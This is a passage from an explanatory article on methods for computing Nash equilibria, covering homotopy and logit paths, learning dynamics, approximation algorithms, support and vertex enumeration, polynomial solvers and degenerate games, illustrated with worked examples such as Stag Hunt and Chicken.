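This method is designed to return a single equilibrium. According to Herings and Peeters, it computes the one that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection would choose for the given beliefs. Van den Elzen and Talman also prove that if every action has positive probability at the start, the path ends at a perfect equilibrium, meaning one that remains approximately valid under some pattern of small mistakes by the players. Not every equilibrium of a degenerate game has this property.

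They also suggested that varying the starting point could in principle find every equilibrium of index +1. They illustrated this with Shapley's example, starting both players at action 2. The path reaches the equilibrium in which both play (1/3, 2/3, 0). The paper lists its index as +1, but the determinant gives −1. The path ends there only because both players become indifferent at the same moment. If player 2 starts from (0.01, 0.99, 0) instead, the path continues past this point and ends at the pure equilibrium.

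The suggestion does not hold in general either. Balthasar's *Equilibrium Tracing in Bimatrix Games* proves that some equilibria of index +1 cannot be reached from any starting point, and that this also happens in games without special payoffs.

### The logit path

A Shannon bonus provides another way to connect an easy problem to the game. We start from uniform play at an infinite temperature, lower the temperature towards zero and follow the equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, the path leads steadily away from the stag:

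| Temperature | Probability of hunting stag |
|---|---|
| infinite | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.446 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 |

The main path ends at (hare, hare). A separate branch, which exists only at temperatures below 0.106, connects the other two equilibria, so a program that follows the main path does not reach them.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that for almost all games this path leads from uniform play to a single Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium. Theodore Turocy treated the path as a homotopy in a 2005 paper and later used it to compute equilibria.

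Chicken is one of the exceptions. The drivers have the same payoffs and both start at one half, so their probabilities of swerving can stay equal all the way to the mixed equilibrium at 0.667. At a temperature of 0.180, branches to the two pure equilibria split off. Even a small difference between the drivers' payoffs removes the ambiguity about which branch to follow. If player 1 gains slightly more from going straight, the path bends towards the equilibrium in which player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves.

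Gemp and his colleagues based their 2022 algorithm for very large games on the logit path. It gradually lowers the entropy bonus and uses gradient descent on sampled payoffs to stay near the path. They regard the single endpoint as an advantage because it partly avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria. If many players each compute an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium unless they all use the same rule to choose one. The least-squares method from Gemp's later paper also returns one answer, because its linear system has only one solution.

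The selected equilibrium may not be the one we want. In Stag Hunt, the logit path and the belief path that starts from 50–50 beliefs both select the risk-dominant equilibrium, (hare, hare), although it gives both players a lower payoff than (stag, stag).

### A path that can cross several equilibria

Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson's global Newton method can find more than one equilibrium on a single path. As Turocy explains, it adds bonuses to the payoffs in a chosen direction, large enough to leave only one equilibrium, and then follows this equilibrium back towards the original game. The bonuses can fall below zero and rise again along the path, and the method finds an equilibrium of the original game each time they pass through zero.

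In Stag Hunt, suppose both hunters receive a bonus *t* for going after the stag. When *t* is large, the only equilibrium is (stag, stag). The path then has three parts:

1. As *t* falls, both hunters continue to hunt stag. The path crosses *t* = 0 at (stag, stag) and continues until *t* = −0.33.
2. The path turns back, and *t* rises while both hunters mix, choosing stag with probability (0.66 − *t*)/0.99. It crosses *t* = 0 at the mixed equilibrium, where this probability is 2/3.
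3. At *t* = 0.66 the probability reaches zero and the path turns again. Both hunters now take the hare, *t* falls, and the path crosses *t* = 0 at (hare, hare).

This direction finds all three equilibria, and their indices alternate between +1 and −1. Suppose instead that the bonus rewards player 1 for hunting stag and player 2 for taking the hare. The path starts at (stag, hare), and player 1 switches to hare when *t* falls to 0.66. The path crosses *t* = 0 at (hare, hare), and player 2 switches to stag at *t* = −0.66. Neither player switches again as *t* falls further. The other two equilibria lie on a closed loop that this path never meets.

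The number of equilibria found therefore depends on the direction. Turocy warns that the method may not find them all, and three crossings in one game don't guarantee that it will find every equilibrium in another. Lemke–Howson is the special case in which only the action with the missing label gets the bonus, and the search stops the first time the bonus reaches zero. Balthasar proves that van den Elzen and Talman's method is also a special case.

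### Learning dynamics leave the mixed equilibrium

Players who learn from experience also follow a path, but their strategies change with time rather than with an artificial bonus. In Stag Hunt, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 hunt stag. Suppose the log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rise at a rate equal to stag's payoff advantage for player 1, which is 0.99*q* − 0.66, and player 2 adjusts in the same way. Biologists call this rule the replicator dynamics. In machine learning, it is the continuous-time version of a standard no-regret method. No regret means that, in the long run, a player's average payoff is at least as high as any fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual play.

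If both hunters start slightly above 2/3, stag is the better action for each. Both raise their probabilities, which makes stag still more attractive to the other, so they move away from the mixed equilibrium. If both start slightly below 2/3, they move towards the hare for the same reason. When one hunter starts above 2/3 and the other below, they can approach the mixed equilibrium for a while, but they reach it in the limit only if they start exactly on the curve

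*p* + *q* = *p*² + *pq* + *q*².

This curve runs through (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1). Play that starts below the curve ends at (hare, hare), and play that starts above it ends at (stag, stag). The region below covers about 74% of the unit square, so a simulation with random starting points would find (hare, hare) about three times as often as (stag, stag) and almost never find the mixed equilibrium.

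In games with two actions per player, a mixed equilibrium of index −1 is a saddle point of the replicator dynamics, meaning that play approaches it from some directions but leaves it in others. Players in Chicken and Bach–Stravinsky therefore also end up at a pure equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium of index +1, such as the one in Matching Pennies, is the centre of closed orbits. Play circles it without getting closer, although the time average of play converges to it.

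In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria: They Do Not Mix* (2020), Lampros Flokas and colleagues studied follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of learning rules in which players choose the strategy that maximises their accumulated payoff plus a bonus such as entropy. They proved that in continuous time, for any number of players, only a strict equilibrium can be both stable and attracting. An equilibrium is strict if each player has only one best response, so strict equilibria are always pure. The proof uses the fact that if we describe the players' states by their accumulated payoff differences, a region of starting states changes shape as the players learn but keeps its volume. The region therefore can't shrink to a point at which all players mix.

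The theorem doesn't apply if the players keep experimenting at a fixed rate, as in Kianercy and Galstyan's model. Their learners gradually forget past payoffs, so a region of starting states can shrink. Enough experimentation can make a fully mixed equilibrium of the game with the entropy bonus stable.

Restarting a learning rule from many random points can reveal several pure equilibria. More restarts don't help find the mixed equilibria, because almost every starting point leads away from them. Even an equilibrium that attracts play can be hard to find if it does so only from a small region of starting points.

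### Approximation algorithms promise one approximate equilibrium

In large games, even one exact equilibrium can take a long time to compute. Other algorithms therefore find a pair of strategies with low exploitability, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Their guarantees apply to every two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1.

A simple algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.5. It works in four steps:

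1. Choose any strategy for player 1.
2. Find player 2's best response to it.
3. Find player 1's best response to that.
4. Let player 1 choose each of their two strategies with probability 1/2, while player 2 keeps the strategy from step 2.

Player 2's strategy is a best response to one half of player 1's mixture, and the other half of the mixture is a best response to player 2. Each player can therefore gain by switching strategies only half the time, and by at most 1, so the average gain is at most 0.5. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, the algorithm ends with player 1 choosing heads or tails with equal probability while player 2 always shows the same side. Player 1 could gain exactly 0.5 by always matching that side, so the bound is tight.

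The algorithm does better if we start with a pure strategy in any of Gemp's three games, because it then returns an exact equilibrium. In Chicken, if player 1 starts with swerve, player 2's best response is to go straight, and player 1's best response to that is to swerve again. But the algorithm stops at this equilibrium, and starting with straight only gives the one with the players' roles reversed.

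Later algorithms lowered the guarantee to 0.3393 and, fifteen years later, to 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li, in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, reduced it to about 0.30954, plus an error that the user can make arbitrarily small. Like its two predecessors, their algorithm begins by changing both strategies step by step to lower the exploitability until no small change lowers it further. The exploitability may still be too high at that point, so the algorithm combines the strategies with best responses obtained during the descent and returns a better pair. The bounds for the two earlier algorithms were already tight, so a lower guarantee required a new way of combining the strategies. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, which proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

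The result settles a long-standing question about what is possible in polynomial time, but it gives little information about the equilibria of a small game. In Stag Hunt, every strategy pair in which both hunters choose stag with the same probability has an exploitability of at most 0.11, so it meets the new guarantee.

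## Which methods list every equilibrium, and what does that cost?

Every equilibrium of a two-player game has a pair of supports, and a finite game has only finitely many pairs, so we can list all the equilibria of a nondegenerate game by trying each pair. Faster programs examine only the corners of certain polytopes. With three or more players, programs have to solve polynomial equations. All these methods become slow as games grow, partly because the list of equilibria can be very long.

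### Support enumeration

In a nondegenerate game, the two supports in an equilibrium have the same size. Player 1 uses only best responses to player 2's strategy, and nondegeneracy means that this strategy has no more pure best responses than actions in its support, so player 1's support is no larger than player 2's. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that it is no smaller.

Von Stengel gives an algorithm that goes through every pair of supports of equal size. For each pair, it solves for the probabilities and checks the inequalities as before. His three-row game, now with both players' payoffs, is:

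| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1: middle** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

There are six pairs of pure strategies, and three pairs of supports in which player 1 mixes two rows and player 2 mixes both columns:

| Rows | Columns | Player 1's probabilities | Player 2's probabilities | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
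| top | left | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | yes |
| the other five pure pairs | | | | no, one player gains by switching |
| top, middle | both | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | yes |
| middle, bottom | both | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (1/3, 2/3) | yes |
| top, bottom | both | (3/2, 0, −1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | no |

The last pair is the one from earlier that fails both checks. The algorithm doesn't try mixing all three rows because player 2 has only one free probability, which isn't enough to make three payoffs equal.

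A game with *d* rows and *n* columns has "*d* + *n* choose *d*" minus 1 pairs of equal-size supports. Each pair corresponds to exactly one way of choosing *d* of the *d* + *n* actions, where the chosen columns are player 2's support and the chosen rows are the ones player 1 does not use. The formula subtracts 1 because choosing all the rows leaves both supports empty. The number of pairs is 9 for a 3 × 2 game, 184,755 for a 10 × 10 game and about 138 billion for a 20 × 20 game.

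### Vertex enumeration

Support enumeration spends time on pairs such as top and bottom, where the payoffs are equal but another row pays more. We can avoid this by including the payoff inequalities from the start. Divide player 1's probabilities by the highest payoff that player 2 can get against them, and call the results *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. No column then pays player 2 more than 1, so

3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ ≤ 1 and 2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ ≤ 1,

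and none of the three numbers is negative. Together, these five inequalities describe a solid with five flat faces, called player 1's best-response polytope. The same steps for player 2 give a pentagon.

Each inequality belongs to one action and gives a point that action's label when it holds with equality. These are the labels of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, so a pair of points is an equilibrium when all five appear. In a nondegenerate game, a point of the solid has at most three labels and a point of the pentagon at most two, so both points must be vertices, the corners of the polytopes. We therefore list the vertices of one polytope and look for a partner for each:

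| Player 1's strategy | Its labels | Labels still missing | Player 2's strategy with those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | middle, bottom, left | top, right | (1, 0) |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | bottom, left, right | top, middle | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | top, left, right | middle, bottom | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 1, 0) | top, bottom, right | middle, left | none |
| (0, 0, 1) | top, middle, left | bottom, right | none |

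The solid's sixth vertex is the origin, which is part of the artificial starting point of Lemke–Howson. The pair of supports with the top and bottom rows is never checked, because the middle row is the only best response to player 2's strategy (1/2, 1/2), so that strategy is not a vertex.

The program lrsNash, which Avis, Rosenberg, Savani and von Stengel described in 2010, works this way. According to Ickstadt and colleagues, it is the best method for finding all equilibria of a two-player game. The reason is the Upper Bound Theorem, which Peter McMullen proved in 1970 and which gives the largest number of vertices that a polytope can have. If the number of rows *d* stays fixed while the number of columns *n* grows, the number of vertices grows at most like *n* to the power ⌊*d*/2⌋, which is *d*/2 rounded down. The number of support pairs grows like *n*ᵈ. With four rows, this gives:

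| Columns | Pairs of supports | Vertices, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 77 |
| 100 | 4,598,125 | 5,252 |
| 1,000 | 42 billion | 502,502 |

If both players have *n* actions, the number of support pairs grows roughly like 4ⁿ and the maximum number of vertices roughly like 2.6ⁿ. A 20 × 20 game has 138 billion support pairs and at most about 40 million vertices.

With a fixed number of rows, no method can do much better than this on every game, because some games have an equilibrium at nearly every vertex and the method has to list them all. Ickstadt and colleagues construct such games. Their formula for a game with four rows and 100 columns gives 5,199 equilibria from 5,251 vertices other than the origin.

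### Homotopy continuation

With three or more players, fixing the supports still leaves polynomial equations to solve. Homotopy continuation starts from a system with known roots and follows each root as the equations gradually change into the ones to be solved, whereas the methods in the previous section follow only one path.

A single equation shows how it works. In the three-player game that Sturmfels solved, Carl's probability *c* satisfies 208*c*² − 322*c* + 123 = 0, or *c*² − 1.548*c* + 0.591 = 0. We start from *c*² − 1 = 0, whose roots are −1 and 1, and solve

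(1 − *t*)(*c*² − 1) + *t*(*c*² − 1.548*c* + 0.591) = 0

while *t* rises from 0 to 1:

| *t* | First path | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.208 | 0.982 |
| 0.9 | 0.466 | 0.927 |
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.862 |

At each small step, the software predicts where the root has moved and then corrects the prediction, for example with Newton's method.

The homotopy method needs a starting system with the right number of roots, and Datta shows how to build one for any number of players and actions. Each equation is a product of linear factors, so we find the roots by setting one factor in each equation to zero and solving the resulting linear equations. For three players with three actions each, the starting system for fully mixed equilibria has six equations in six unknowns and ten roots. Datta gave these roots to the homotopy program PHCpack and followed them to the equations of another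 game of the same size. Two of the ten resulting roots were real, and both had negative entries, so this game has no fully mixed equilibrium.

This conclusion is justified because, by the theorem of Bernstein and Kouchnirenko, almost every game of this size also has ten roots. Each path then ends at a different root, so the ten paths reach all of them. Datta warns that a path may run into a game with infinitely many equilibria on the way, so it is wise to have several starting systems ready.

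The paths don't depend on each other, so different processors can follow them at the same time, but there can be a great many. By McKelvey and McLennan's rule, finding the fully mixed equilibria of a three-player game takes 2 paths when each player has two actions, 10 with three, 56 with four, 346 with five and 5,280,932 with ten.

To find the other equilibria, we repeat the calculation for smaller supports. Three players with three actions each have 7³ = 343 combinations of supports. In a typical game we can skip the 108 in which exactly one player mixes, because that player would be indifferent only by coincidence. This leaves 235, including 27 pure combinations that we can check just by comparing payoffs.

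As Datta described it in 2006, the open-source program Gambit finds all equilibria this way, by solving for the fully mixed equilibria of each smaller game. Version 16 does this with the command gambit-enumpoly. It also has a command for two-player games, gambit-enummixed, which enumerates vertices.

Homotopy software returns decimal approximations, which are worth checking. For the equilibrium in Portakal's three-player game, it returned 0.142857…, 0.285714… and so on. Portakal converted these to the nearest simple fractions, (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) and (5/9, 1/9, 1/3), and all twelve equations then gave zero. This check works only for rational equilibria, and those of three-player games are often irrational. Datta mentions interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds on a root but requires a lot of computation when there are many unknowns.

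### Gröbner bases

A Gröbner basis, which is an exact rewriting of the system, can also give the roots without eigenvectors. If we order the terms suitably, the last equation of the new system contains only one unknown. We solve that equation, then substitute its roots into the others to find the remaining unknowns one by one.

Datta's special game for three players with two actions each is small enough to do by hand. Multiplied out, its equations are:

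- *qr* − *q* − *r* + 1 = 0
- 4*pr* − 2*p* − 2*r* + 1 = 0
- 16*pq* − 4*p* − 4*q* + 1 = 0

The basic step combines two equations so that their leading terms cancel. Multiply the second equation by 4*q* and the third by *r*, and subtract. The term 16*pqr* disappears. Three products of two unknowns remain, and we can use the original equations to replace each of them. What is left, after doubling, is 7 − 4*q* − 6*r* = 0. Further steps of the same kind turn the whole system into:

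- 2*p* = *r*
- 4*q* = 7 − 6*r*
- 2*r*² − 3*r* + 1 = 0

The last equation gives *r* = 1/2 or *r* = 1, and the other two then give the solutions found earlier, (1/4, 1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/4, 1). The general procedure, Buchberger's algorithm, keeps adding equations obtained in this way until no pair of equations produces anything new, which always happens after finitely many steps.

Datta used the computer algebra system Singular to find one Gröbner basis for all games of this size, with letters in place of numerical payoffs. The last equation is again quadratic in player 3's probability, and the sign of its discriminant shows whether a particular game has two real solutions or none. This kind of information is hard to get from a numerical solver. However, the coefficients of the basis take up more than a page, even for the smallest possible three-player game.

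### How do eigenvector solvers compare?

Vermeersch and De Moor published the most direct evidence in May 2026. In their tests on 50 systems, the homotopy program PHClab was usually the fastest, but their own toolbox, MacaulayLab, solved slightly more of the systems. They also counted how many systems each program solved within a given multiple of the fastest time, and MacaulayLab caught up as the multiple grew. They tested general polynomial systems, not games, so we can't tell from these results which program would find equilibria faster.

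Homotopy continuation needs as many equations as unknowns, while MacaulayLab can also handle systems with more equations than unknowns. One system in the collection has eight equations in four unknowns and ten solutions. Gemp's equations for a game with an entropy bonus also outnumber the unknowns. As he writes them, a game with two actions per player has six equations in four unknowns, but two of the six are redundant, so a user of homotopy software could drop them. MacaulayLab can also find the finite roots of a system that has infinitely many roots at infinity.

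For two-player games, polytope methods are the natural choice because the equations become linear once we fix the supports. The table compares the work for games where both players have the same number of actions. Its last column gives the number of roots an eigenvector solver must compute with Gemp's entropy bonus at 1/τ = 3.

| Actions per player | Most equilibria possible | Pairs of supports | Vertices other than the origin, at most | Roots with the entropy bonus |
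|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 7 | 19 | 7 | 729 |
| 4 | 15 | 69 | 19 | 6,561 |
| 5 | 31 | 251 | 41 | 59,049 |

When each player has five actions, a person could check the 41 vertices in a spreadsheet, but the full Macaulay matrix would need 47,000 TB of memory. The vertices also lead to exact equilibria of the original game, while the roots of the polynomial system lead only to approximations. Without the entropy bonus, an eigenvector solver would have far fewer roots to compute, but typically still one for every pair of supports.

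Eigenvector solvers have other advantages. They work the same way for any number of players, whereas best-response polytopes exist only for two. Unlike homotopy continuation, which tracks paths from a starting system, they use only standard matrix calculations. Gemp's scanning solver doesn't need to hold the whole matrix in memory. These advantages would matter most in games with three or more players, which Gemp's eigenvector experiments did not include.

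### How many equilibria can a two-player game have?

Quint and Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate *n* × *n* game has more than 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, the number in the matching game, where both players receive 1 for the same choice and 0 otherwise. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel settled the last open case in 2025 by proving that the conjecture holds for *n* = 5. For larger *n* it is false:

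| Actions per player | 2ⁿ − 1 | Most equilibria in a known game | Upper bound from the number of vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| 6 | 63 | 75 | 111 |
| 7 | 127 | 151 | 239 |
| 8 | 255 | 383 | 659 |

The record games use polytopes with the largest possible number of vertices, and their number of equilibria grows roughly like 2.414ⁿ. For *n* = 8, Ickstadt and colleagues tested every labelling of these polytopes in a nine-day computer search and found none with more than 383 equilibria. Other polytopes might give more.

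In November 2026, the same three researchers published results for games in which the players have different numbers of actions. With three rows and *n* columns, player 1's polytope is a three-dimensional solid with up to *n* + 3 faces and 2*n* + 2 corners. One corner is the origin, which is not an equilibrium, so the game has at most 2*n* + 1 equilibria. To find out when a game reaches this number, Ickstadt and colleagues use the index, which is +1 or −1 for each equilibrium. Equilibria at two corners joined by an edge have opposite index. So if every corner of a face belongs to an equilibrium, the index alternates around the face, which is possible only if the face has an even number of sides.

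A game with 2*n* + 1 equilibria therefore needs a solid whose faces all have an even number of sides. The cube is such a solid for *n* = 3, and it belongs to the 3 × 3 matching game, which has seven equilibria. No such solid exists for *n* = 4, so a 3 × 4 game also has at most seven equilibria. Ickstadt and colleagues construct one for every *n* from 5 upwards and show that it leads to a game with 2*n* + 1 equilibria. By a simple case of the four-colour theorem, the solid's faces can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours always differ. If each colour stands for one of player 1's rows, all three rows appear at every corner, and every corner other than the origin gives an equilibrium.

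Their example with six columns is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 |

This game has 13 equilibria. The game treats the three rows alike, so we can group the equilibria by player 1's strategy:

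| Player 1's strategy, up to reordering the rows | Player 2's columns in the first case | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1, 2 | 3 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 1, 2, 6 | 3 |
| (3/8, 5/16, 5/16) | 1, 5, 6 | 3 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 4, 5, 6 | 1 |

The first three columns alone form a matching game with seven equilibria. Adding three columns that help player 1 in the same way but give player 2 different payoffs brings the total to 13.

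The maximum for 4 × 5 games is 17 equilibria, well below the 26 that the number of vertices would allow. The proof starts from complete lists of the possible polytopes. Most of them can't lead to more than 17 equilibria because of how their edges connect the vertices, which leaves 39 shapes for player 1's polytope and 68 for player 2's. A program tried all 362,880 ways of labelling each of the 2,652 pairs, almost a billion cases, and never found more than 17 equilibria.

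Games with very many equilibria are useful for testing solvers, but the most extreme ones rarely arise in practice. Ickstadt and colleagues warn that their constructions are "numerically brittle" because the payoffs differ greatly in size and rounding them can change the number of equilibria. The number of digits needed seems to grow in proportion to the number of rows. But random games can also have many equilibria. Andrew McLennan and Johannes Berg showed in 2005 that the expected number grows exponentially with the size of the game, under certain assumptions about how the payoffs are drawn.

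### Is there a second equilibrium?

A user may only want to know whether the equilibrium a program has found is the only one, but this is hard to determine too. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and NP includes many scheduling and routing problems.

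Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed how to turn any logical formula into a game. Both players have a default action, and choosing it is always an equilibrium. The game has other equilibria exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The default equilibrium is easy to find, but checking whether it is the only one requires deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. The same construction shows that counting the equilibria is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of such a formula.

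Finding one equilibrium is hard in a different sense. We already know that every game has one, but several groups of computer scientists proved between 2006 and 2009 that finding it is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions must exist because a path, like those the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows, has to end somewhere. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in this class.

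Listing every equilibrium can be slow even when finding one is fast. If the sum of the two payoff matrices has rank 1 (it has rank 0 in a zero-sum game), an algorithm can find one equilibrium in polynomial time, but the game can have exponentially many equilibria.

These results are all about games in which the number of actions grows for both players. If one player's number of actions is fixed, vertex enumeration finds every equilibrium in polynomial time, so the results are no obstacle for small games.

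### Large games with simple payoffs

*Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff, 2025) studies games that may have many actions but whose payoff matrices both have low rank. If player 1's matrix has rank 2, every row is a combination of the same two rows. Player 2 may have hundreds of actions, but their probabilities affect player 1's payoffs only through two weighted sums.

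The method shrinks the game in four steps:

1. Choose a number *t* other than zero and compute the singular value decomposition of *A* + *tB*. If this matrix has rank *k*, the decomposition gives two matrices *U* and *V* with *k* columns each.
2. Replace the payoff matrices *A* and *B* with the much smaller *k* × *k* matrices *U*ᵀ*AV* and *U*ᵀ*BV*.
3. Replace each strategy *x* of player 1 with *U*ᵀ*x* and each strategy *y* of player 2 with *V*ᵀ*y*. Each player now chooses a point in a polytope with *k* coordinates.
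4. Find the equilibria of the small game. A pair (*x*, *y*) is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when (*U*ᵀ*x*, *V*ᵀ*y*) is an equilibrium of the small one.

The last step requires that the small matrices contain all the information in *A* and *B*. They do when the columns of *A* + *tB* span all the columns of *A* and *B*, and its rows span all their rows. This condition held in most experiments. When it fails, choosing another *t* rarely helps, because almost every *t* already gives *A* + *tB* the highest rank that any *t* can give.

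Feinstein and colleagues tested the method on ten random 500 × 500 games whose payoff matrices had rank at most 2. The small games are then at most 4 × 4, and solving each one took about 10 seconds on average on a desktop computer. Support enumeration would be infeasible for a 500 × 500 game, which has about 10²⁹⁹ pairs of equal-sized supports.

In these random games, each of player 1's 500 rows depends on two whole numbers between −3 and 3. There are only 49 such combinations, so many rows must give player 1 exactly the same payoffs. The games are therefore degenerate and can have infinitely many equilibria, so the method lists only the extremal ones, which are not mixtures of other equilibria. All the rest are mixtures of these.

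The small game can have a different number of extremal equilibria from the original. In an 8 × 9 example, Feinstein and colleagues found 16 in the original game and 12 in the small one. But the equilibria formed four sets in both games, and they proved that these sets always correspond one to one and give the players the same payoffs. A user who needs the original game's extremal equilibria has to recover them from these sets.

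## How can a solver meant to find everything still miss an equilibrium?

Support enumeration is sure to find every equilibrium only if the game is nondegenerate. New methods often need the same condition, including the faster solver for games with any number of players in *A Hybrid Support Enumeration Algorithm for Efficiently Finding All Nash Equilibria* (Liu and Mitani, 2026). A degenerate game can have infinitely many equilibria, so a solver that lists separate points can't return them all. Even in a nondegenerate game, rounding errors can make a solver miss some equilibria.

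### A game with two segments of equilibria

In the following game, both players receive 1 unless they choose bottom and right together:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let *x* be the probability of top and *y* the probability of left. Top always gives player 1 a payoff of 1, while bottom gives an expected payoff of *y*, so player 1 is indifferent when player 2 always chooses left and otherwise prefers top. Likewise, player 2 is indifferent when player 1 always chooses top and otherwise prefers left. The equilibria are therefore all the pairs with *y* = 1 and all the pairs with *x* = 1. They form two segments in the unit square that meet at (1, 1).

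The equations for this game are

*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 0

*y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*) = 0.

Every point on the lines *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 is a root, and so is (0, 0), which is not an equilibrium. We get the same equations, apart from a constant factor, from Stag Hunt if we raise each hunter's payoff to 1.0 for taking a hare while the other hunts stag. That game has exactly two equilibria, so infinitely many roots don't always mean infinitely many equilibria, and we still have to check the payoff inequalities along each line.

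An eigenvector solver doesn't get as far as checking them. The table compares the dimension of the Macaulay null space with that of the original Stag Hunt:

| Degree of Macaulay matrix | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Game with two segments | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The dimension keeps rising by two, one for each line of roots. Vermeersch and De Moor's toolbox normally checks for a gap between finite roots and roots at infinity only after the dimension stops changing, so here it would never check. An option makes it check at every degree instead. That helps when all but finitely many roots lie at infinity, but here the lines run through the finite plane, so no gap ever appears.

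### Describing a segment by its ends

Polytope methods can describe the whole set of equilibria because they need to find only its corner points. In this game, the corners of the best-response polytopes, apart from the origins, are the four pure strategies. Three pairs of these strategies are equilibria, namely (top, left), (top, right) and (bottom, left). As in the low-rank games of Feinstein and colleagues, every equilibrium is a mixture of these extremal equilibria.

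A mixture of corner points is not always an equilibrium. Halfway between (top, right) and (bottom, left), both players choose their strategies by tossing a fair coin. Each earns 0.75 on average but could earn 1 by switching, so this is not an equilibrium. A complete list of equilibria therefore has to include both the corner points and which of them can be mixed.

Von Stengel explains how to find out. We link a corner strategy of player 1 to one of player 2 whenever the two form an equilibrium. We then look for the largest groups in which every strategy of player 1 has a link to every strategy of player 2. Here there are two:

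- Player 1 chooses top, and player 2 chooses left or right.
- Player 1 chooses top or bottom, and player 2 chooses left.

Within a group, any mixture of player 1's strategies paired with any mixture of player 2's is an equilibrium. These sets are called maximal Nash subsets, and together they contain every equilibrium of the game. In a nondegenerate game, each is a single point.

### What support enumeration does with a segment

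If we try only supports of equal size, we find the three pure equilibria but miss the segments between them, because inside a segment one player mixes and the other doesn't. If we include unequal supports, the linear equations can have infinitely many solutions. For example, when player 1 plays only top, player 2 is indifferent and the equations don't determine *y*. A program designed to find one solution for each pair of supports has to handle this case separately.

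The documentation of a Python library gives another example. In Nashpy's *Handle Degenerate games*, player 1's payoffs in a zero-sum game are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Rows 2 and 3 are identical. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses row 1 half the time and splits the other half between rows 2 and 3 in any proportion, while player 2 plays (1/2, 1/2, 0). These equilibria form a line segment, and support enumeration and vertex enumeration both return its two endpoints.

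The library's Lemke–Howson routine does worse. In the first result listed, player 1 chooses each row with probability 1/3, which is not part of any equilibrium because player 2's best response would be column 1, and player 1 should then always choose row 1. The algorithm itself can handle such games. Von Stengel describes a tie-breaking rule that has the same effect as changing the inequalities by infinitely small amounts. Each step is then unique, and the path ends at an equilibrium.

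### An entropy bonus turns segments into points

An entropy bonus is largest for the even mixture of two actions, so a player who is otherwise indifferent between them prefers that mixture. Each player then has exactly one best response to any strategy of the opponent.

The polynomials show more directly why no segment survives. If a system has a whole curve of roots, some of them lie at infinity. For this game, Gemp's equations have no roots at infinity when 1/τ is at least 2, so all their roots are isolated. (At τ = 1 the argument fails. With a weight of exactly 1/2, every pair of probabilities with *x* + *y* = 3/2 is a solution.)

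Solving the equations for the game with two segments gives:

| 1/τ | Weight γ | Regularised equilibria (*x*, *y*) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | (0.658, 0.658) | 0.117 |
| 5 | 1 | (0.934, 0.593) | 0.027 |
| | | (0.593, 0.934) | 0.027 |
| | | (0.784, 0.784) | 0.047 |

As 1/τ rises further, the three solutions in the lower rows approach (1, 1/2), (1/2, 1) and (1, 1), which are the midpoints of the segments and the corner where they meet. The output looks like that of an ordinary game with three equilibria, but the supports suggest that the game is degenerate. At (1, 1/2) player 1 uses one action and player 2 uses two, which is impossible in an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game.

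### When a tiny change in the payoffs decides the count

Computers usually store payoffs with about 16 significant digits, so a solver may not be able to tell a degenerate game from one that is almost degenerate. Suppose we change the top-left payoff of both players by one ten-billionth:

| Change | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| +10⁻¹⁰ | one: (top, left) |
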